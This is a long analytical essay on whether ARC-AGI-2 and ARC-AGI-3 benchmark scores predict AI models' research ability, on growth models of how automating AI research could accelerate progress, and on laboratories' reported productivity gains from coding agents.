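The agents in the shadow evaluations started well but went wrong when they got unexpected results, which looks like a shortage of fluid intelligence. If that is the cause, models that score higher on tests of fluid intelligence should do better research. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the obvious tests to check, because he designed them to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Between March and November 2026, the best score on the latest version rose from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent. There is much less evidence about how well the same models do research.

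### What ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 ask of a system

An ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the system has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that every object falls as if it had weight. People spend about 30 seconds on a task from the first version of the test (2019) and about 300 seconds on one from ARC-AGI-2 (2025), which requires several steps of reasoning. The puzzles contain no words and need no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and geometry.

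*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the ARC-AGI-3 test, which consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the keys or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experiment. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and in later levels the player has to combine what they have learned.

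The designers wanted every game to be new, so they compared games in pairs. If one program could solve both games and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. They also kept 110 games private and made them different from the 25 public ones, and harder.

### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. For each level, let h be the action count of the middle-ranked person among those who completed it, and let a be the AI system's count. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on playing the games from images, gives the rule that the official scoring program applies:

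S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore gets 1 per cent for the level, so blind trial and error scores almost nothing. Later levels also count for more. Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5, and an agent finishes only the first three, using twice as many actions as the person on each. Each of those levels scores 0.25, so the game scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10 per cent. The agent would have scored 40 per cent if it had used as few actions as the person.

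The Foundation states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but a typical person would score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

The test does not penalise thinking between moves. This favours machines, which can think at length about every move if someone pays for it. GPT-6 Astra's best run, in September 2026, cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the Foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. But the rule makes the test more relevant to AI research, where a laboratory can think at length before a large training run but can afford very few such runs.

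### From under 1 per cent to 100

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose first. In 2025, o3 scored 1 or 2 per cent, and the winning entry in that year's contest scored 24 per cent. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 72 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol had also passed 90 per cent.

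ARC-AGI-3 held out a little longer.

| Model | Month (2026) | Score on ARC-AGI-3 | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50 per cent | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 per cent | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 per cent | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 per cent | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9 per cent | Developer's own memory features |

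The last two rows describe the same model under two different harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With the other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, the model also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises long histories.

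ARC Prize's *Results* lists later scores of 97.7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1 for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100 for GPT-6.2, all from November. These scores probably also relied on the developers' own memory features, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 99.9, not its 62.7.

OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness then in use discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long, so the model had to keep working out the game again. When OpenAI turned on two settings that fixed this, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted such settings as fair as long as they were not made for the test and every customer could use them. A low score can therefore result from poor learning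 or from a harness that discards what the system has learned.

### The same models as researchers

Only two models have been tested on both ARC-AGI-3 and the shadow evaluations of Kirgis and colleagues. Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the reviewers rejected both of its papers. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and it made nearly all the same mistakes as Opus. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not bring success at open-ended research.

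Both models scored badly on ARC-AGI-3 and both failed at research, but GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the research question in Codex, where it has the memory settings that the standard harness removes. Its ARC-AGI-3 score with those settings is therefore a better guide to its abilities in Codex than its standard score. With them it scored 38.3 per cent, about four-fifths of the average tester's estimated 48 per cent. It still gave up on its research approach too early, even though it learned unfamiliar games nearly as well as an ordinary person.

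For scored research, the comparison can include four models from Prime Intellect's August speedrun trial.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Share of the human improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20 per cent | 82 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 per cent | 54 per cent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 per cent | 36 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 per cent | 8 per cent |

The models rank in almost the same order in both columns, with only the top two swapped. But of the 24 possible orders for four models, four would match at least this closely, so chance alone would produce such a match one time in six. The match could also arise because newer and larger models tend to be better at most things, including puzzles and tuning optimizers, whether or not one ability depends on the other.

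### Practice at the test

Developers may have trained their models on puzzles like these. The Foundation believes this has happened with the first two versions of the test, by accident or on purpose. A company could have a model invent ARC-style puzzles, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, an unseen puzzle would usually be close to a familiar one. The model would then be using crystallized skill on a test of fluid intelligence.

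The Foundation's evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much it had practised.

Specialised training can produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that the company trained only on ARC data. After about four hours on one chip, it solved roughly 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but only 17 per cent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its training included no scientific papers or code, so its score is not evidence of research ability.

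The case is less clear for ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and Anthropic has not explained the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games, where it improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

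Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that an odd result on one game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, though much less than its ARC-AGI-3 score suggested. On Witness as a whole, the scores of Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly. In the speedrun trial, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 again performed about equally, but Fable 5 did far better, so even a private puzzle test did not reveal the largest difference in research ability among the three.

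Astra's result is harder to explain by practice alone, because the games were private and it used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Still, someone who had played thousands of puzzle games would also need fewer moves than a member of the public who had played none. With the memory features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", which suggests that it hardly needed to deliberate at length before each move.

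### What the games leave out

Perhaps fluid intelligence is real, the games measure it, and research requires it along with other things. Astra's behaviour makes this quite plausible. In a setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze game, added rules for combat, built a model of the patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. A scientist investigating an unfamiliar system does much the same. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claims more generally that real tasks also require dealing with novelty and ambiguity, planning, and adapting.

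But ARC-AGI-3's rules never vary by chance. If a key should move a block and the block stays put, the player can reject the hypothesis after one test. Quickly dropping whatever fails is efficient in the games, but it is close to what ruined the shadow projects, because small machine learning experiments often miss good ideas. The games also end a level when the player reaches the goal, whereas researchers have to judge for themselves when a question is finished. The shadow agents also budgeted poorly and forgot instructions, and the games don't test for either failure. ARC Prize accepts that the games lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

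OpenAI's figures also suggest that mastering the games is not enough for research. In October, a month after Astra's near-perfect score, the company's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

A model can do useful technical work without a good score on ARC-AGI-3. The newsletter writer Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved few of the benchmark's games, with post-training a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by itself. OpenAI also credits Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Both achievements had a clear target, though, and neither shows that a poor learner could choose a research question and pursue it. No model with a low score has done so successfully.

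Third, the games may partly measure something unrelated to research, such as reading a picture from a table of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. The Foundation disagrees, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game once researchers at Duke University gave it a specially designed harness. But that harness let the model use code to search and transform its record of the game, so it may also have made the grids easier to read. If perception matters a lot, some of this year's gains would help an agent very little with a puzzling training run.

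### Which gains came first

If fluid intelligence were driving improvements in research, ARC scores should rise before scores on research tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks they did, because ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in late 2024, before coding agents became widely useful. When o3 achieved its high score that December, agents were still failing most of the hardest CORE-Bench tasks, which involve rerunning published research.

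With ARC-AGI-3 the order is reversed, and agents did well on research tasks before they scored well on the test. They had nearly mastered CORE-Bench by December 2025. In March 2026 Opus 4.6 led ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 0.5 per cent, but it could already make Anthropic's test program run 30 times as fast. Prime Intellect's models were also recovering much of the gain humans had made in the speedrun while they still scored between 8 and 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

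Neither sequence is strong evidence of causation. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems probably improved both coding and ARC-AGI-1 scores, and companies had more reason to train models on coding. The scoring rule of ARC-AGI-3 also hides early progress. If a model learned to finish every level but used five times as many actions as a person, its score would rise from 0 to only 4 per cent. Scored research tasks have no such penalty, since an agent that succeeds on its hundredth cheap attempt gets full credit.

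### What a proper comparison would need

Two models in open-ended research and four in scored research are too few to show whether tests of fluid intelligence predict research ability. To have a good chance of detecting a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, researchers would need about 20 models, and more if several came from one company and shared their training. They would also need a range of research questions and graders who didn't know which model had written which paper. The models would need the same memory features on the games as in the research, and the games would have to be new to them in kind as well as in detail.

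General ability is the hardest factor to separate out. It would help to study models that do well on one test and badly on the other, such as Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, which scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. If such a model did research as well as models with similar coding skill and much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores, the ability that ARC-AGI-3 measures would seem unimportant for research. Companies also restrict some models' help with frontier AI research, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, and this can lower a model's research results without affecting its puzzle scores.

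A cheaper experiment would use a single model. Turning on two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games without changing the model itself. Giving it the same research question with and without those settings would show whether they also help it recover from a failed hypothesis.

Kirgis and colleagues plan a follow-up. If Opus 5 writes better papers in it than Opus 4.8 did, that would fit the idea that fluid intelligence matters, but the improvement could also come from Opus 5 being the better engineer. Testing Astra and its successors would be more revealing. If a model that learns unfamiliar games in half as many moves as a person still settles on a method within hours and never reconsiders it, then the model lacks an ability that ARC-AGI-3 does not measure.

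## How much automating part of the work could speed up AI progress

An AI system that never questions its method can still write code, run experiments and check results for a researcher who does. If such systems did most of a laboratory's work and people did only the part that needs fluid intelligence, the laboratory's pace would depend mostly on how long people took to do their part.

### The part that people keep

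Imagine a project that takes 100 days. AI systems learn to do 80 days' worth of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project now takes 20 days, so it goes five times as fast. If AI takes over a share s of the work at no time cost,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s).

If automated tasks take almost no time, automating 90 per cent of the work makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 95 per cent makes it 20 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. Going from 90 to 95 per cent doubles the speed, as does going from nothing to 50 per cent, so automating a few of the last tasks can matter as much as automating the first half.

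A fivefold speed-up is the upper limit, because real systems take some time. If they work ten times as fast as people, they finish their 80 per cent of the project in eight days, and the whole project takes 28 days instead of 100, a speed-up of 3.6 times.

The formula also assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Suppose a laboratory has 20 people who choose research directions and 80 who carry them out, and everyone is busy. If AI takes over the work of the 80, the laboratory goes five times as fast only if those 80 people can choose directions as well as the original 20. If none of them can, the laboratory chooses directions no faster than before, and its only gain is that it can explore each one more thoroughly.

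Automating a fixed share of the work speeds up research only once. After AI has taken over its 80 per cent, the project takes 20 days, and making the systems a thousand times better at the tasks they already do saves nothing more. A laboratory that stays at five times its old pace gets through a year's work every ten weeks, but its pace isn't rising. For the pace to keep rising, the human part has to keep shrinking, from 20 days to ten, then five, and so on. People who think AI research needs a general learner expect the human part to stop shrinking at some point, because they think the remaining work needs an ability that the systems lack.

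### When experiments have to wait for chips

Even a laboratory with no human part left would have to wait for experiments to finish. If it hired ten times as many researchers and bought no chips, many of them would be queuing. Economists describe such situations with a production function, a formula for how much a combination of inputs produces. A common one, with equal weights on research labour L and computing power K, is

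R = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here R is the amount of research done, and both inputs are measured relative to today's levels, so L = 10 means ten times today's labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. If labour becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to chips, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more labour per chip.

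At an elasticity of zero, researchers and chips are like drivers and taxis, and extra drivers are useless without extra cars. At higher values, researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by thinking longer about which experiment to run or by testing ideas on smaller models. With computing power fixed, the formula gives these speed-ups:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
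| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | No limit | No limit |

When σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to R = 1 / (½/L + ½/K). With K held at 1, unlimited labour removes the first term and R reaches a ceiling of 2. A project in which AI has taken over half the work has the same ceiling, but here the remaining half is waiting for chips. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, which has no ceiling, though R grows only with the square root of labour.

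Nobody knows which column applies to AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attempt to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power was inconclusive. The equal weights are also only illustrative. In the paper's theory, a laboratory that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to its weight, and the paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour gives only about 2.2 times the research.

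Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Agents would compete with those experiments for chips.

### Returns to research

A laboratory with more research labour should get better software, and better software gives it more research labour. Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The returns to research, r, measure this as the number of times AI software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 2, doubling the total effort makes the software four times as efficient.

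The research organisation Forethought uses this quantity in a model of a laboratory that has fully automated its research and has a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. More researchers add to the total research effort faster, but each doubling of that total takes more work than the last.

Suppose the first doubling of total effort takes 12 months. If we ignore duplicated work, these two effects together make each later doubling take 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

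| Returns to research (r) | Months for each of five doublings of effort | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 15, 18, 22, 28 | 11 times |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 181 times |

In the model, progress accelerates only when r is above 1, because the extra researchers then more than make up for the harder problems, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. When r is below 1, the feedback still helps, but progress gradually slows.

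Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates r by comparing how fast software has improved in several fields with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1. Forethought therefore concludes that the first systems able to automate all of AI development might produce much more capable ones within months, without new chips.

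The estimate of r depends heavily on figures for algorithmic progress, which are uncertain. With research effort tripling every year, r is exactly 1 if software efficiency also triples each year, and about 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Headcount is also a rough measure of research effort, because it leaves out computing power.

Scarce chips raise the threshold that r must exceed for progress to accelerate. With an elasticity of 1 and a weight of one half on labour, twice as many AI researchers produce only 1.4 times as much research, so r must be above 2. With a weight of one third, it must be above 3. Forethought responds that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips can run more of them. If every doubling of software efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, the threshold would return to 1. That assumption seems reasonable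 for small experiments, but not for those that a laboratory has to run near the size of its largest model.

The model also assumes that AI has taken over all the research. If a fixed team of people still has to do even a tenth of the work, total effort can't exceed ten times its old level, however many AI researchers the lab runs. A high r then makes the increase in effort produce more progress, but it can't keep the pace rising.

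### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues model the more familiar case, where AI helps researchers without replacing them. They call a loop self-sustaining if progress would accelerate with no growth in staff or chips. In their calibration, the loop's strength is the product of three quantities: the returns to research, the extra research effort from each additional point of AI capability, and the points of capability that better algorithms bring. It is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

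They take r to be about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, so the loop sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise at least doubles research effort, or increases it by roughly 15 per cent per point. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9 per cent per point, because Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over a period in which Claude's score rose 16 points. That self-reported gain is probably inflated.

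A loop below the threshold still amplifies gains in research effort. At 9 per cent a point, the product is about 0.56. Suppose a laboratory hires enough people and buys enough chips to raise its research effort by 10 per cent. Efficiency eventually rises by 10 per cent, which improves the AI systems and raises effort by a further 5.6 per cent, which leads to another 3.2 per cent, and so on. The total gain is about 23 per cent, more than twice what the new staff and chips would have achieved without the feedback.

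The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. They had almost no direct evidence on how much extra research a more capable model produces. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine co-authors list several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

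### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All these calculations leave out the extra chips that a more successful AI company can afford. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, US National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) adds two wider kinds of feedback. Advances in one field make research in others more productive, as faster chips do for software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

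In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is a date at which growth in the model becomes infinite, which would not happen in the real economy. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on a model of this kind, reports that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Hardware research matters especially, because its returns have diminished much less than those of other fields.

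Systems without fluid intelligence could plausibly do 13 per cent of the tasks in many jobs, but the 13 per cent has to include work in laboratories, chip factories and the rest of the economy, where grading is often harder than in software. Growth in a model can also be explosive in the mathematical sense yet take decades to become noticeable. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic feedback out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower. The six-year simulation starts by assuming that AI has taken over all software research, which is the point in dispute.

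### How long each round takes

A laboratory has to design, train and test a better AI system before that system can speed up research. Most of these models instead treat progress as continuous, with each improvement helping as soon as someone finds it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each cycle takes the "generation time" and shows that it changes which kinds of growth are possible.

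Ord starts from an equation that many of the models share:

rate of improvement = k × A^(1+λ−β).

A is the efficiency of the software, λ measures how much extra researchers add after allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.6, the exponent is 1.3. Any exponent above 1 makes A infinite by some finite date. This is the same condition as r being above 1, because r equals λ/β, and both r and the exponent are above 1 when λ is larger than β.

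A cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round takes a fixed time. If a round takes six months, for example, a laboratory completes two a year, and each can improve the system only by a finite amount, however large. Ord proves that a singularity requires A to grow without limit over the rounds, and the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

His examples show that the size of each improvement matters little to whether there is a singularity. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. But if the n-th round takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if that round adds only 1/n to A. It would arrive after about a century of almost imperceptible gains, while the first process would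 pass any practical limit within a few rounds. So we can infer little about how dangerous the growth would be from whether a model contains a singularity.

Ord instead expects growth to speed up for a while and then settle. Each round now takes people months. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds become shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Eventually rounds can't get any shorter, because training and testing take a minimum amount of time. Growth then becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, until the system approaches the limits of its hardware, algorithms or training data. If the shortest possible round took a month and each round doubled efficiency, the software would become about 4,000 times as efficient in a year. Ord also points out that simply making progress ten times as fast as today would fit a decade of it into each year.

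*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a similar limit using a quantity that works like the reproduction number of a disease. This number compares how much a gain in research ability raises later productivity with how much harder further progress has become. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, even if the laboratory does an enormous amount of research within each cycle.

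Burtsev's model also separates fast progress from self-amplifying progress. Hiring staff and buying chips can speed up research without changing the reproduction number. Several laboratories can pass the threshold together when none does alone. If each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own and adds 0.4 to the other's through shared papers and tools, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1.

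More workers can't always speed up research, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. If ten one-day experiments each depend on the result of the one before, they take ten days whether one agent or a million work on them. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* criticises the usual growth models for assuming that research can absorb any number of workers at once. According to the essay, a technological explosion is still probable once machines can do research and development.

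### Chollet's claim that science advances linearly

A brilliant researcher has to wait as long for an experiment to finish as a dull one does. Chollet made a broader version of this argument in a 2017 essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

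Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system, because its results include better tools for doing science. If self-improvement led to explosive progress, we should see it there. But he thought scientific progress was "measurably linear", even though the resources devoted to science have grown enormously. In his view, physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and mathematics moves no faster now than in 1920. He attributed this to bottlenecks, where one part of a system improves but other parts hold it back. For example, as knowledge grows, scientists need more years of training and specialise more narrowly. He claimed that in AI, human brains "were never a significant bottleneck".

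Yudkowsky broadly accepted that science had not accelerated recently. He blamed the way people organise it, especially bureaucracies that obstruct their own work, and people's inability to copy knowledge between brains, which means every new scientist has to start again. He didn't expect a single, unified AI to have either problem. He also thought that capable agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of stopping when some resource ran short.

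In his reply on brains, Yudkowsky guessed that AI progress might speed up by a factor of 50 if researchers thought 1,000 times as fast but could use only the computers they already had. They would choose smaller and quicker experiments. He thought that making the computers 1,000 times as fast instead would speed up progress by a factor of five at most.

If the production function has equal weights and an elasticity of 1, a thousandfold increase in labour gives a speed-up of 32, not far from Yudkowsky's estimate of 50. With an elasticity of 0.5, it gives only 2. His estimate therefore depends on researchers being able to replace a lot of computing power with thought. He wrote in 2017, when AI laboratories trained much smaller models, so experiments may well be a tighter constraint now.

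Chollet's historical evidence is compatible with an acceleration. The growth models start from much the same observation, that a steady rate of progress has required an ever larger research effort. But science has never been able to turn its results directly into more scientists, because each one takes decades to raise and train. If better software produced more AI researchers within weeks, the feedback would be far stronger, and whether progress accelerated would depend on r. Human science has never had this kind of feedback, so its history can't settle whether progress would accelerate.

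Whether progress is linear also depends on how one measures it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. A rating is the logarithm of a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent, so those odds have grown exponentially. Chollet's comparison of two halves of a century in physics relies on judgements about discoveries, and nobody can say whether those judgements are more like the ratings or the odds.

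The economist Benjamin Jones calls the issue here the "marginal returns to intelligence" in research (*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, 2025). If waiting for experiments takes up half of the time, even a perfect researcher can only double the pace by thinking faster. This limit applies to a general learner as much as to a skilled but inflexible system. However, intelligence could also reduce the number of experiments needed. Bottlenecks therefore generally weaken the case for explosive progress, but they make research taste more valuable.

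### Systems that are skilled but learn inefficiently

The models of full automation assume that enough AI labour can replace any human researcher. That assumption poorly describes the agents in the NanoGPT speedrun, which found some improvements that people had missed and then got stuck. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) formalise the picture of low and high branches in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*.

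In the model, people can find every possible improvement, while agents can find only a share λ of them, the apples on the lower branches. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in Ord's equation.) The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × exp(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × exp(−h),

where h and a are the search efforts of people and agents, each multiplied by how quickly they find apples. Take a tree that nobody has touched, on which agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples. However long they search, 40 per cent will remain, because extra agent effort shrinks only the first term. Agents are cheap, so a laboratory should use them first and go back to people when the lower branches are nearly bare. People then continue to reduce what is left at the same proportional rate as before.

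Better agents therefore produce a jump in progress with each new generation of models, but they do not permanently change the pace between jumps. A laboratory that releases models often might not notice the jumps, especially since human discoveries can open up new work for agents. The simple model leaves out this effect.

The jumps could still add up to a self-sustaining process if the apples make the agents taller. Suppose a new model reaches ten centimetres higher than the last, and the improvements it finds there let its successor reach another eight centimetres higher. If each gain is 80 per cent of the one before, the reach levels off after growing by 50 centimetres in total. If the first ten centimetres instead lead to a gain of 12, and each later gain is also larger than the one before, the process continues without people. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, the outcome depends on how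 densely the apples grow just above the agents' current reach. Systems without fluid intelligence could start an acceleration if AI still has a great many simple improvements left to find, but not if the next gains depend on a few deep ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way an acceleration could stop, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. If AI reduces that process's share to almost nothing, training becomes nearly twice as efficient, but the other process then uses nearly all the computing power that training still needs. Some processes also have a limit on how much they can improve. For example, code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result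 takes few resources.

A feedback loop can also be strong without making AI better at most things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy, and the loop requires only the narrow kind. A company's systems could become superb at cutting the cost of training while remaining mediocre at work that no program can grade. Progress might then be very rapid in software, mathematics and other fields with checkable results, and slow elsewhere. Ord reaches a similar conclusion about efficiency, arguing that even unlimited computing power might not be enough for present methods to master a skill that nobody can reliably score.

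If the missing broad skills include efficient learning, such a loop would not by itself create a general learner. In Burtsev's model, improvements within one research paradigm become harder to find as the paradigm nears its limit, and the reproduction number eventually falls below 1. Even a strong acceleration could therefore end, unless a major advance raises the limit.

However, a narrow system might find such an advance by accident. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that optimizes only for a benchmark score but discovers an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates its own weights while in use. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad. How likely this is depends on whether the bootstrapping argument holds, and especially on whether small steps can lead to such an algorithm.

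## How much faster AI development has become in the laboratories

The amount of extra research each better model brings determines whether the feedback loop accelerates, and only the laboratories have the data to measure it. They publish figures on code, on the hours their agents work and on what staff think of their own output. In November 2026 an outside group also estimated how much faster one company's models are improving. The estimates range from about two to twelve times, largely because they measure different things.

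### Code that Claude writes

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. Before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar figure for his company in April, though he included code that the models had only co-written.

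The share depends heavily on which code is counted. Amodei had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90 per cent of Anthropic's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that the average was nearer 50 per cent for merged code, and nearer 90 per cent if scripts run once and thrown away were included. The 80 per cent figure counts only merged code. It is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's contributions and the remainder includes files that other programs generate automatically.

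Output per engineer is a better guide to speed than the share of code written by AI, because an engineer who has Claude write a program she would otherwise have typed herself raises that share without producing anything extra. At Anthropic, the number of lines of code each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

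Some of the extra code also goes into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company didn't save four years of labour, because it had been putting the job off. A more reliable API also does little to produce a better model.

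### What staff think of their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, so it should exclude clean-up jobs like the one above. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

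There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge the way AI affects their productivity. In a randomised experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still shows that developers can misjudge whether AI tools are speeding them up or slowing them down.

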